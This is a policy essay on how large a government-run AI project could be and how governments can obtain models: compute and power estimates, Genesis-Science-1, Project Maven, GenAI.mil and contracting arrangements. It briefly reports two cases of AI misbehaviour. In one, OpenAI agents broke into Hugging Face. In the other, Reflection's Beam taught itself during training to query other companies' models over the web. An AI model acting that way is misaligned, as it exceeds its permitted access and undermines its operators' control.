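*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), written for Epoch AI in July 2025, estimates how large a training run the United States could carry out by the end of 2027. It imagines a project that the government starts, that brings together the private sector's compute, and that receives a share of GDP similar to that of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of GDP at its peak, equivalent to about $122 billion a year today. NASA received about 0.8% at the peak of Apollo, equivalent to $244 billion.

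Their first calculation starts from the larger budget:

1. The project spends $244 billion a year for three years, with 80% going to hardware.
2. In the first year, a dollar buys 2.2 × 10^10 16-bit operations a second, which works out at about $45,000 per H100. It buys 30% more in each later year. The three years' purchases add up to about 17 million H100e.
3. The chips all work on one model for 100 days at 40% of their top speed. Using 8-bit arithmetic doubles that speed, and the run comes to 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP.

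In their second calculation, Berg and Ho forecast Nvidia's sales in the United States and assume that the project gets nearly all of the chips. That gives 27 million H100e, which they estimate is enough for about 3 × 10^29 FLOP. Their headline figure of 2 × 10^29 lies between the two results. A training run of that size would be about 500 times as large as Grok 3's and nearly 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's.

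The first calculation holds up, although 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP is about 5,700 times GPT-4's training compute, not the 10,000 times that Berg and Ho give at that point. The second has a larger problem, because 27 million H100e give only 1.8 × 10^29 FLOP when run through the third step above. To reach 3 × 10^29, the chips would have to achieve 65% of their top speed, well above the 40% in the first calculation. The real disagreement is therefore between 17 million and 27 million chips, a factor of 1.6, and the headline figure is reasonable for the larger fleet. At the Manhattan Project's share of GDP, the first method gives 0.6 × 10^29 FLOP, half its earlier result.

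The power estimate looks much too low. Berg and Ho estimate a need for 7.4 GW, a little more than New York City uses on average, and conclude that electricity would not be the main obstacle. But 27 million actual H100s would draw about 38 GW, based on their figures for a server and its cooling. Their assumption that chips become 40% more efficient each year roughly halves that. The rest of the reduction seems to come from counting the 40% utilisation rate again, as if a chip running at 40% of its top speed used 40% of its power. Such a chip draws most of its full power, because it spends much of the remaining time moving data or waiting for other chips.

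Without that discount, the project would need about 18 GW. Using the GB200 figures applied earlier to OpenAI's fleet gives a similar estimate of about 22 GW. Rubin chips would lower the requirement, but even half of 22 GW is more than the 8.8 GW of new gas-fired capacity that Berg and Ho counted as planned for 2027. A single site of this size would be much harder to power than Berg and Ho suggest, though spreading the run over several sites would help.

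### How private spending changed the comparison

Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, planned about $725 billion of capital expenditure between them for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware (2026) in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. That is three times the Apollo-sized budget of $244 billion a year and six times the Manhattan-sized one. The comparison isn't exact, because some of the companies' money pays for warehouses, offices and data centres abroad, but matching its own past spending would no longer make the government the biggest spender.

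OpenAI alone might have half the compute of Berg and Ho's imagined national project at the end of 2027, when the project was supposed to finish, though it would be using much of that compute to serve customers. This estimate assumes twelve gigawatts of GB200s, or about 14.5 million H100e, in line with the company's own forecast for 2027. If OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025 instead quadrupled in each of the next two years, it would have about 28 million, slightly more than the whole project.

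Buying chips on that scale would therefore not put the government far ahead. At Berg and Ho's prices, a full year of Apollo-sized spending in 2027 would buy about 7.3 million H100 equivalents. OpenAI would have about 7 million at the end of 2026 if its compute quadrupled that year.

A national project could still gain a lead by pooling the companies' compute. The five American laboratories in Epoch AI's estimates together had computing power equivalent to about 6.1 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, 3.5 times as much as OpenAI alone. With compute growing fourfold a year, that is a lead of about 11 months. Berg and Ho similarly conclude that consolidation alone might move progress forward by about a year. But the government would have to take over the companies' chips and put them to a single use, and it would depend on the companies even more than it does now.

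### What the estimate leaves out

The estimate was for three years of purchases ending in 2027. They would have had to begin in 2025, but no such project did. If the same purchases began in January 2027, they would finish at the end of 2029. Chips would be cheaper by then, but the companies would also have grown for two more years.

Procurement would probably add to the delay. Congress normally grants money one year at a time, and agencies generally can't start new programmes under a stopgap funding law. Large buyers of computing power have to order a year or more in advance, and Argonne took most of a year just to get from an announcement to a request for ideas about financing. In an emergency, Congress could approve several years of money at once and waive purchasing rules. The project would still have to wait for power equipment and buildings, and a sudden order for millions of chips would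 raise prices for all buyers, including the project itself.

Berg and Ho acknowledge that a team can't jump straight to a run 500 times larger than the previous record. Methods that work on a small model may fail on a large one, so developers do a series of trial runs and fix what goes wrong at each size. Berg and Ho cite GPT-4.5, which took OpenAI longer and required far more human effort than the company had expected. The timing also conflicts with the assumption that every chip is used in the run. A 100-day run that ends on 31 December 2027 has to begin in September, so chips delivered in the last months of the year would arrive too late. The trial runs would also need many of the chips delivered earlier.

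The calculation leaves out staff. The federal pay ceiling and citizenship rules would make it difficult for an agency to hire a frontier team, although a contractor could employ the engineers. A project that took over the companies' chips would presumably need their staff too, but engineers can resign. Some would welcome the mission, but others joined their company for its research culture, its shares or its policy on military work, and might not be willing to join a government programme.

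Merging the companies would also end the competition between them. Rival laboratories have tried different methods on the same problem, and a company that chose badly could see from the others' results that it had fallen behind, as Meta did in 2025. A single project might spend a year on a poor design without realizing it. The Manhattan Project dealt with this risk by developing several ways of making bomb material at the same time. An AI project could also support competing teams, but dividing the compute among them would lose some of the advantage of pooling it.

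A large project is still possible, but this suggests that the two-year acceleration in Berg and Ho's article is close to the best case. Supporters of a national project mostly argue for it on other grounds, especially security.

### The case for a national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case in June 2024 in Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project*. He argued that superintelligence would decide the balance of military power, so the United States could not leave it to start-ups. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

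- Foreign intelligence services will try to steal the model's parameters, which would give them the finished system without the cost of training it.
- A private company can't withstand a full effort by a major state. Protecting the system would require strict vetting of staff, secure workplaces and guarded data centres, which only the government can provide.
- Nobody elected the chief executives of AI companies, and it would be dangerous for one of them to command what may be the most powerful weapon in the world. Elected governments have laws, courts and a military chain of command to restrain its use.
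- Companies in a race may ignore warning signs. A project that controlled the leading work could afford to slow down and use part of its lead to make the system safe.

Aschenbrenner imagines something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture of cloud companies, AI laboratories and the government. He doesn't insist on nationalisation, but a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He mainly predicts that the government will be running some such project by 2027 or 2028, whether or not people like the idea.

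In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar proposal its top recommendation. It asked Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence before China. It wanted long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a priority rating that would put their orders ahead of other customers'. The rating would help most where money alone can't shorten the wait, such as for transformers, turbines and grid connections.

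*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) gives the most detailed account of the security problem. Harris and Harris founded Gladstone AI, a company that has advised the US government on AI risks. Over a year, they interviewed more than 100 people, including former special forces soldiers, intelligence officers and laboratory staff. They conclude that China has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories. One researcher told them of a joke that his laboratory was China's leading AI lab because of all the spying.

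Harris and Harris worry about the buildings and chips as well as the staff. American data centres rely on Chinese-made components that could be secretly designed for surveillance or sabotage, and Taiwan makes most of the chips. These weaknesses are difficult to fix after construction, so Harris and Harris argue that the United States should start building a secure, gigawatt-scale data centre well before it is certain to need one. They also want an equivalent of the nuclear chain of command, so that no single person can use the system unchecked.

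Much of their evidence is anonymous and some of the text is blacked out, so outsiders can't check how badly any particular company performs. Public evidence includes hacking attempts on OpenAI's staff and the theft of AI trade secrets from Google. The companies have probably improved their security since then, but a commercial laboratory with thousands of employees still seems unlikely to be able to keep its most valuable files from a determined major power for years without government help.

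### Why a project may be neither necessary nor inevitable

The government can help secure frontier AI without building its own model. Intelligence agencies can warn companies about attacks, test their defences and vet people who volunteer for sensitive posts. Congress could make strong security a legal condition of training the largest models, or the government could require it of its suppliers. Most of the measures that Harris and Harris recommend for a national project would also protect a private one.

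Government control doesn't guarantee secrecy, either. The Manhattan Project had guarded sites and military counterintelligence, but the physicist Klaus Fuchs still passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union while working at Los Alamos. Harris and Harris recognise that a national project built from today's components could inherit the weaknesses they describe. They also report that a large fraction of researchers at the leading American laboratories are Chinese nationals. Vetting strict enough to exclude all of them might close one route for spies, but it would also remove many of the people who know how to train the model.

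Critics of Aschenbrenner's prediction also question the comparison with nuclear weapons. Electricity, steel, explosives and computers became essential to armies, yet governments didn't take over the industries that made them. The military bought the ordinary product and kept the last steps secret, such as the design of a particular bomber. Nuclear weapons were different because their essential materials had few other uses and the government was the only lawful customer. If a general-purpose model is more like electricity, the government can buy it and protect its own data, tools and plans.

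The weakness of this argument is that some models need very little adaptation to become dangerous. For example, nobody had built a secret weapon around the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. That danger gives the state a good reason to control who uses certain models and how companies store them, but a weaker reason to train one itself.

Aschenbrenner's point about command is also harder to settle than it looks, because the answer depends on whether one is more afraid of a reckless race or of a single controller. A superintelligent system under one company would put enormous power in private hands. A single government project would strengthen whoever controlled the executive branch, and Harris and Harris concede that traditional checks and balances weren't designed for this. Several competing companies under common legal rules would divide the power, but they would find it harder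 to slow down together.

By late 2026, the evidence on whether a government project was inevitable was mixed. Congress had just refused $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers, and a project at the Manhattan Project's share of GDP would need about 100 times as much every year. But Aschenbrenner expects early reluctance. The first government committee on uranium gave Enrico Fermi only $6,000, and the full atomic programme didn't begin until more than two years after Einstein's letter to the president. In 2020, Congress approved trillions of dollars within weeks once it could no longer ignore the pandemic. A catastrophic cyber attack or clear proof that China had taken the lead might change opinion just as quickly. The current budget is good evidence that no such project is under way, but it is a poor guide to how Congress would react to a shock.

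A government couldn't keep a project on this scale secret for long. The Manhattan Project hid whole towns, but that was before satellites. Epoch AI has used satellite images to estimate the capacity of xAI's Colossus, and a gigawatt site also needs power lines, cooling equipment, thousands of construction workers and a huge order from a small number of chipmakers. The government could conceal what a model was doing, but not the data centre. Other countries would see it and might speed up their own programmes or plan to sabotage this one, which makes it less likely that the government could gain a long lead before anyone noticed.

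A secret government laboratory on OpenAI's scale is very unlikely to exist already. A classified data centre of 50 megawatts might pass for an ordinary government facility, but with GB200 chips it would have the computing power of about 60,000 H100s, or 3.5% of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025. An intelligence agency could use it to adapt open-weight models or train smaller ones.

### What the government could build on its own

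A smaller project could produce a capable model without taking over any company. If all of Lux trained one model for 100 days, with its chips achieving 30% of their 16-bit speed, the run would use about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than GPT-4's. Solstice could provide about 10^27 FLOP in the same time, 2.5 times as much as Grok 3 used, although scientists would be unable to use the machine during the run. With modern methods, either run would produce a much better model than its compute suggests. Solstice might be enough for an experienced team to follow the leaders.

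Government laboratories can download open-weight models for free, so the government would need a reason to train its own. The most convincing reason is control. An agency that trained its own model could choose all the data, include classified material, check for deliberate tampering at every stage and decide when the model changed. Argonne's laboratory service offers open models partly because companies may alter their own without notice, which makes experiments hard to repeat. Training an open-weight model further gives an agency some of this control far more cheaply, but it can't remove all doubt about what the original developer put in.

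The chips and building would cost at least the $6 billion that Argonne is seeking, and the 310 people priced earlier would cost another $800 million a year. The United States could easily afford that, which is about a twentieth of what it would spend in a year at the Manhattan Project's share of GDP. But either Congress would have to pay for the machine or investors would have to want a share of its time. A laboratory director would also have to be willing to give one model priority over hundreds of scientific projects.

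## Judging contractors, and dividing research, development and operation

A government that can't build a frontier model could try to order one, as it orders warships and satellites. Very few contractors could build one. Most do other jobs that governments also need, such as adapting a finished model, connecting it to official records or running it on a secure network. Anyone judging a contractor's bid has to know which of these jobs it covers.

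### Weapons makers, integrators and small model builders

Weapons makers have the longest record on large secret projects. Lockheed Martin builds the F-35 fighter, and RTX makes Patriot air defences and jet engines. Both employ thousands of engineers with security clearances and know how to test software that can kill people if it fails. But their research budgets are small compared with what a frontier developer spends on compute. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, or about $62 million a day. The last column of the table shows how long each budget would last at that rate.

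| Company | What the money paid for | Amount | Time it would last at Anthropic's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX | Its own research and development, 2024 | $2.9 billion | 47 days |
| Lockheed Martin | Its own research and development, 2024 | $1.6 billion | 26 days |
| Palantir | Research and development, 2024 | $508 million | 8 days |
| Arcee AI | All the models it built in 2025, including salaries | About $20 million | 8 hours |

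The first three amounts come from the companies' annual reports, and the fourth from Dina (2026), *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation*. The comparison is a little unfair to the weapons makers, because the Pentagon pays separately for much of the research on weapons it orders. Even so, Lockheed's free cash flow in 2024, the cash left after it had run and invested in its business, was $5.3 billion, less than the cost of Anthropic's compute for one quarter.

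A government could solve the money problem by paying for the chips itself. Weapons makers are used to waiting for an order and having the customer reimburse their costs as the work proceeds. With $20 billion a year from Congress, Lockheed could rent a large cluster. It would still lack people who had managed a frontier training run, and the usual contract would make them harder to hire. When the government reimburses a contractor's costs, it covers each employee's pay only up to a limit, about $671,000 for 2025. That is more than twice the maximum for federal employees and about half of what Meta's best-paid research engineers could earn. Agencies may make exceptions for scientists and engineers, but otherwise any pay above the limit comes out of the contractor's profit.

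Weapons makers use other companies' models. Lockheed has added Meta's Llama to its AI tools, and Anduril, a younger weapons company, agreed in December 2024 to work with OpenAI on defending against drones. Weapons makers' main strength is making AI work inside an aircraft or a missile battery, which OpenAI and Anthropic have little experience doing.

Integrators such as Palantir and Accenture connect models to the people who use them. If an officer asks which of her vehicles will be fit to move next week, the integrator's software finds the maintenance records she is allowed to see, passes them to a model, shows her the answer with the records behind it, and logs the exchange. Palantir sells software for this. Accenture, a consultancy with more than 750,000 employees, mostly supplies people who redesign a customer's procedures and train its staff. Hansen reports in *DOE Taps Reflection AI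 for Genesis Mission* that both companies have joined the mission. Neither trains frontier models, so a government that hires an integrator also needs a model from another source.

Small model builders do train their own models. Reflection AI has the larger budget of the two that work with the Department of Energy. Business Standard's *Nvidia-backed Reflection unveils open AI model to rival Chinese models* reports that the company has made billion-dollar deals for computing power with SpaceX and the cloud company Nebius. In October 2026, Reflection announced Beam, a model for programming and other multi-step tasks, and planned to publish its weights later that month.

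Reflection's Beam model performs respectably but trails the top open models. On a test of command-line work it scored 80.1, compared with 81.0 for GLM 5.2 from China's Z.ai and 90.6 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, according to Help Net Security's *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026). On a test of software engineering it beat GLM 5.2 by 0.4 points and trailed DeepSeek's model by almost 30. Reflection claims that Beam needs three to four times less computing than GLM 5.2 for similar reasoning scores. The formula behind this claim omits several costs of serving users, so a buyer would have to measure the saving on its own work.

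Arcee AI, a San Francisco company founded in 2023, has far less money, but the Department of Energy chose it to develop the department's first open-weight science model.

### Who does what on Genesis-Science-1

Arcee and the department announced Genesis-Science-1 on 22 July 2026. It will be a model for long scientific computing jobs, and anyone will be able to download it. Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* sets out the division of labour:

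- Arcee obtains the compute, prepares the training data and trains the model. It also builds the restricted environment in which the model will run, and carries out the release.
- The national laboratories supply scientific material such as experimental data, simulation logs and research software. They choose representative tasks, design the tests and check the model's results.
- Outside universities, companies and laboratories can offer further data, tests and expert reviewers.

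The laboratories' contribution is hard to get elsewhere. A scientist often inherits an old Fortran program, a simulation that stopped halfway and several conflicting logs, and has to decide what to trust and what to run again. Little of this material is on the public internet. Arcee plans to recreate such situations, including the failures, and train the model to work through them. To pass, the model must take a job from plan to final report, change its approach when the evidence changes, and leave a record that another researcher can check.

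The U.S. Department of Energy keeps some control over what goes into the programme and how the model is used. Its staff review material before it enters the programme, which matters because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to extract what it has learned. When the model is in use, people must approve decisions about safety, security, publication and the use of resources, and the model gets no blanket access to the department's systems. However, these rules aren't built into the open weights, so a laboratory that runs its own copy has to set up the permissions and keep the logs itself, as the department acknowledges.

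The schedule is very fast for a government programme. Arcee's announcement gave outside contributors until 6 August to apply with basic training data. The department published its announcement only on 7 August and moved the deadline to 14 August on its portal. Contributors who pass five checks, including one on legal rights to the material, have two weeks to deliver, and new rounds will open about every three months, according to the U.S. Department of Energy. With deadlines this late and a release due by the end of the year, most of the new material can probably influence only the later stages of training. Arcee AI's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026) confirms that the company is building the model on top of its next general-purpose one.

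Neither announcement gives a price. The government appears to be contributing data and expert time while Arcee obtains the compute, which is a cheap way to get a model. It also makes the project depend on the finances of a small company.

### How far Arcee is from the frontier

Arcee's largest published model, Trinity Large, is the best evidence of what the company can do. It has 400 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion of them for each token, a short piece of text. This design, called a mixture of experts, saves a lot of computing by sending each token to only a few of the model's many specialised parts. Arcee trained the model on 17 trillion tokens, according to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026).

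Those figures are enough to estimate the size of the training run. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, two to produce a prediction and four to work out how to correct the parameters. Multiplying 6 by 13 billion and by 17 trillion gives about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Measure | Arcee | A frontier developer | Arcee's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP | GPT-4 (2023): 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 1/16 |
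| Training compute | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP | Grok 3 (2025): 4 × 10^26 FLOP | 1/300 |
| Chips | About 4,700 H100e for the run | OpenAI's fleet, end of 2025: 1.74 million H100e | 1/370 |
| Spending in 2025 | $20 million on all its models | OpenAI's research and development: $19 billion | 1/950 |

The Decoder reports that the run used 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips for 33 days. At 2025 prices for three-year rentals, this would cost $5 million to $6 million, so most of the $20 million must have been spent on people, data, experiments and smaller models. By a rough estimate, the chips averaged about a tenth of their top speed. Sparse designs like Trinity's are hard to run efficiently, and a more experienced team might have got more speed from the chips.

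Arcee's engineering was still impressive for its budget. The team tested its methods on models with 6 billion and 26 billion parameters before training one with 400 billion. Early attempts at the large model were unstable because the software that distributes tokens among the experts kept overcorrecting. The team replaced it with a gentler method and finished training without any sudden jumps in the error rate. Arcee, though small, shared the work with two other companies. Sirovatka and colleagues are only 23 named people and a team from DatologyAI, a data company, and seven of the 23 work for Prime Intellect, which supplied the compute.

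Arcee's financial risk was greater than its engineering risk. Dina reports that the company had $30 million in the bank when it decided to train its own models, and that it spent about two-thirds of it. A large company can absorb a failed run of that size, but Arcee might not have survived one. In September 2026 it raised at least $150 million more, at a valuation above $1 billion. The new money can fund several more models, but it would pay for less than three days of Anthropic's compute.

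Trinity's scores are typical of a capable follower. An early version, without training in step-by-step reasoning, scored 63.3% on a test of graduate-level science, according to Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Preview*. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, from the family that disappointed users in 2025, scored 69.8%, and DeepSeek's R1 had scored 71.5% a year earlier. The later reasoning version did much better on practical tasks. Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Thinking* reports 98.2% on a programming test and 94.7% on a test of customer-service work. Those are the company's own results, and scores so close to the maximum can't show how far the model is behind a stronger one.

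As of mid-November 2026, there was no sign that Genesis-Science-1 or any scores for it had been released. Arcee has promised a "trillion-parameter-class" model by the end of the year. The Chinese company Moonshot released a model of that size, Kimi K2, in July 2025, so the parameter count alone wouldn't make Genesis-Science-1 unusual. If it used 35 billion parameters per token and trained on 30 trillion tokens (both numbers are assumed for illustration), the training run would take about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of GPT-4's. Better methods and the laboratories' data would make it far more useful than GPT-4 for some scientific tasks, but it would not be a frontier model.

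Arcee isn't aiming for the frontier. *Arcee AI trained four models for $20 million* (Garfinkle, 2026) describes its strategy as trying to catch up with Chinese developers rather than OpenAI. Its immediate target is GLM Flash, one of Z.ai's lighter models. A national laboratory could have reason to pay such a company because it may need to keep one version of a model for years, retrain it for a narrow field and run it without sending data to anyone. Arcee also argues that it matters who trained a model and under which country's laws.

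That is a strong reason for an American laboratory to avoid building on Chinese models, but a weaker reason to train a new one, because Argonne already offers its scientists open-weight models from American companies. Arcee concedes that adapting an existing model would have been faster and cheaper. Reflection has argued that "You can't do scientific discovery on a closed model", according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026). That is an exaggeration, since the Genesis Mission's partners include the makers of several closed models. Genesis-Science-1 will be worth training if the laboratories' material makes it clearly better at their work than an adapted open model. The tests that the laboratories are designing could show whether it is, if they are run on both models.

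### Project Maven and the route from a laboratory to a military unit

Military AI involves more organisations than Genesis-Science-1 does, and some have withdrawn. The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. It hired companies to train software to identify vehicles, buildings and people.

Google was one of those companies, and many of its employees learned of the work in early 2018. About 4,000 of them signed a letter against it, and around a dozen resigned. That June, Google announced it would not renew the contract, which ran out in March 2019. Google had put the contract's value at $9 million, though leaked emails suggested the work might grow to up to $250 million a year. Google also promised not to build AI for weapons, but dropped that promise in February 2025.

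Google's departure didn't stop Maven, because other companies could also train image-recognition software. Palantir took over much of the work and built Maven Smart System, which puts data from satellites, drones and other sensors on one map, marks possible targets and passes them to the people who decide what to do. In May 2024 the Army gave Palantir a five-year contract for the system worth up to $480 million. A year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion, and the system had more than 20,000 users. Over five years, the higher ceiling averages about $255 million a year, which is what Anthropic spends on compute in four days. Connecting and running AI for an army costs far less than staying at the frontier, and a company that does it well may not know how to train a large model.

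Language models came later. Claude's way into Maven Smart System is a good example of how responsibility moves from one organisation to the next:

1. Anthropic trained Claude for the general market. The Pentagon neither ordered the model nor supplied data for it.
2. Anthropic adapted it for national security customers. In June 2025 it announced special versions that refuse fewer requests involving classified material.
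3. Amazon hosted it on a cloud that the Pentagon had approved for secret data.
4. Palantir connected it to the military's records and decided, with the customer, which users could see what.
5. Military staff put questions to it and used the answers in their work.

Each organisation knows only part of the system. Anthropic can't see the secret documents, and the officer reading an answer can't see how Anthropic trained the model. If the answer is wrong, the fault may lie in the model, an outdated record or the way Palantir's software selected the evidence. Finding the fault requires cooperation from companies that have an interest in avoiding blame.

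Removing a supplier from the chain is difficult too. When the Pentagon told its staff in early 2026 to stop using Anthropic's products, Reuters reported that Palantir would have to replace Claude and rebuild parts of Maven's software. Integrators advertise the freedom to change models, and they can switch faster than anyone else. But the instructions, tests and working habits that suit one model often don't suit its replacement.

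The results also depend heavily on the people who operate the system. Emelia Probasco of CSET, the Georgetown research centre, described in 2024 how an Army corps had used Maven for targeting exercises. Its officers estimated that about 20 people with the system could match the output of a cell of more than 2,000 in Iraq in 2003. The estimate compares an exercise with a war, and it comes from the unit that was trying to make the system work. Bloomberg reported the same year that soldiers in the corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. A commander who doesn't know those numbers may trust the software too much, rather than using it to search large areas and having a person check each target.

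### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil gives the whole Pentagon access to commercial chatbots. It opened in December 2025 to more than 3 million military members, civilian employees and contractors, starting with Google's Gemini. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials said then that ChatGPT, Grok and Claude would soon follow. ChatGPT and Grok arrived on 31 August 2026, almost nine months later. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic kept Claude off the portal.

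The Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI in mid-2025. The companies earn much less unless the department orders the full amount, and even $200 million would have paid for only about three days of Anthropic's compute in the spring of 2026. The Pentagon is a prestigious customer, but it spends far too little with these companies to pay for their models.

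The stages are the same as for Maven, but development took less work. OpenAI trained the model and adapted the product around it into ChatGPT Mil, which offers chat, shared files and customised assistants for planning, policy, logistics and administration. All three products run in environments approved to Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's standard for sensitive but unclassified data. The department runs the portal, and units build their own tools on it. Tucker (2026) reports in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that ChatGPT's approval followed months of security testing.

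ChatGPT was delayed by almost nine months, which was longer than the best open-weight models' lag behind the leading models in cyber abilities. Soldiers might therefore have done as well with an open model that the Pentagon already had permission to run. The delay should be shorter for later versions, because the department has now approved the environment as well as the model. But a government that buys access still can't use frontier models until its own security staff approve them.

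Approval at Impact Level 5 covers how safely a system stores and processes data, so an approved model can still give bad advice. It also doesn't settle what the model may reveal by combining records. MeriTalk reports that Garrett Lee of the software company Broadcom described a hypothetical system that reads maintenance schedules, supply data and deployment plans. In his example, if someone asked which units would struggle over the next 60 days, the system could produce an assessment of military weaknesses more sensitive than any document it had read. Broadcom sells security products, so Lee has an interest in raising the problem. Still, someone in the unit, rather than Google or OpenAI, has to decide how to classify such an answer.

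Kelley (2026) reports in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* that almost 1.7 million people, a little over half of those eligible, had used GenAI.mil by July 2026, before ChatGPT and Grok were added to the platform. The total includes anyone who tried it once, so it is better evidence of access than of value.

The most convincing gains come from small teams working directly with a unit. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, said that his team built a tool in a tent with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division and cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15. Another tool, for the football World Cup, cut the time for a report from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. Both figures come from the people who made the tools, and neither includes the time needed to check the output, though checking would have to be very slow to cancel gains this large.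 Building the tools required someone who knew the unit's work and someone who knew what a language model could do, but not a new model. A government can employ both kinds of people.

### Four arrangements a government can choose

A government that wants more than a chatbot can choose how much of the work to take on. It can buy access to a finished model, order a version adapted to its needs, pay for an open-weight model, or own a facility that a contractor runs. The costs and times in the table are rough estimates for entries without a named example.

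| Arrangement | Cost | Speed | Security | Control | Usual way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy access | Up to $200 million per supplier at the Pentagon | Weeks to sign, then months for approval | The company keeps the weights; an approved cloud holds the data | Low: the supplier sets the terms and changes the model | The two sides fall out, or the supplier withdraws |
| Order an adapted model | Millions to hundreds of millions of dollars | Months to a year | It can run on secret networks, but the supplier usually owns the weights | Medium: the government can choose behaviour and delay changes | The adapted version falls behind the ordinary one |
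| Fund an open-weight model | From $20 million for a small family to over $1 billion | Six months to two years | The government runs its own copy, but so can its enemies | High over its copy, low over the next version | Stronger models overtake it, or the builder runs out of money |
| Own a facility that a contractor runs | At least $6 billion for a large site, plus staff | Two to five years | Potentially the highest: guarded site and vetted staff | High over the site and mission, lower over the experts | It opens late with old chips, or Congress cuts its budget |

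Buying access is the cheapest arrangement at the start, partly because companies want the government's business. In August 2025 OpenAI offered US agencies ChatGPT for a year at $1 per agency, and Google charged 47 cents for Gemini. These prices are unlikely to last, and an agency may have built its work around the product by the time they rise. The Pentagon reduced this risk by putting three suppliers on one portal, but it could still lose access to all three if they objected to the same use.

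An adapted model suits work that an ordinary product refuses or does badly, such as answering a bomb-disposal team's questions about explosives. The government should expect to pay for adaptation more than once, since each new base model needs its own training, testing and security review. If that takes six months and the supplier releases a better model every four, soldiers will always be using an outdated one. If the government keeps the training examples and tests, each round costs less, and a second company can start from them if the first one leaves.

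Funding an open-weight model protects the government if a supplier changes its mind, because no company can take back a copy the government already holds. But a foreign army can download the same file, so the government can't put secrets into the published model, though a laboratory can later train a private copy on classified material. The government also has to monitor what the model does on government networks. Help Net Security reports that during training, Reflection's Beam learned on its own to search the web for other companies' language models and query them. A laboratory with sensitive data would have to block this behavior.

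The fourth arrangement, the government-owned, contractor-operated facility, has the most impressive history. The state pays for the site and equipment and sets the mission, while a company or university hires the staff and runs the facility. The Manhattan Project used this arrangement almost everywhere. At Hanford, in Washington State, the chemical company DuPont designed, built and ran the reactors that made plutonium. It took the job in late 1942 for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and the first reactor started in September 1944. DuPont wanted to leave after the war, so General Electric took over the same plant in 1946. Contractors still run 16 of the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories under similar arrangements.

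This arrangement would solve several problems for a government AI project. The operator could hire outside the civil service, and the government wouldn't have to rebuild the team when it changed operators, because most of the laboratory's staff normally keep their jobs. But AI companies would have a conflict of interest that DuPont, which sold no plutonium to anyone else, didn't have. OpenAI or Google would be running a laboratory whose model might compete with its own, so it would have a strong reason to keep its best people and ideas for itself. A university or a weapons maker would avoid this conflict but has no experience training frontier models. The most workable version would probably pair a neutral operator with engineers on loan from several companies, though those engineers would have to share methods that their employers keep secret from each other.

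Government-owned supercomputers also take a long time to acquire. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory ordered El Capitan in August 2019, and it topped the world rankings in November 2024. The five-year wait was tolerable for simulating nuclear weapons, because that work changes slowly, but an AI machine ordered in 2019 would have been designed before GPT-3.

The Department of Energy has already moved away from owning everything. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said in May 2026 that "the government is not going to design the new biggest machines", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government-Industry Partnership Model* (2026). Oak Ridge leases Lux, supplies the building, power, cooling and data, and operates the machine. It opened Lux in November 2026, four months after its July target but only about a year after announcing it. El Capitan took several times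 as long. In exchange, the laboratory gave AMD about half of the machine's hours and accepted a lease that will eventually end.

For office work, buying access makes sense, since losing a supplier is only an inconvenience and the newest model is often the best. Open weights are more useful to a scientific laboratory that must repeat an experiment in ten years. An intelligence agency may need an adapted model on a secret network and an open one in reserve. A government should own a facility only for work it couldn't bear to lose if a company refused to do it or went bankrupt, and it should expect to use something else for several years until the facility is ready.

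## Judging countries other than the United States

No other country has nearly as much computing power as the American companies, but China's developers remain within months of those companies. China is therefore a useful guide for other countries, which will also have to work with far fewer chips than the leaders.

### Companies and the state in China

Companies build China's best models, and the state supplies some of what they need. Alibaba pays for its Qwen models out of online shopping and cloud computing, much as Google pays for Gemini out of advertising. A hedge fund backs DeepSeek. Moonshot, which makes Kimi, is a start-up with money from Alibaba and Tencent. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, grew out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. Its revenue in 2025 was only $105 million, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report by the US government's Center for AI Standards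 and Innovation (CAISI). Investors valued the company at $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and at $65 billion by July.

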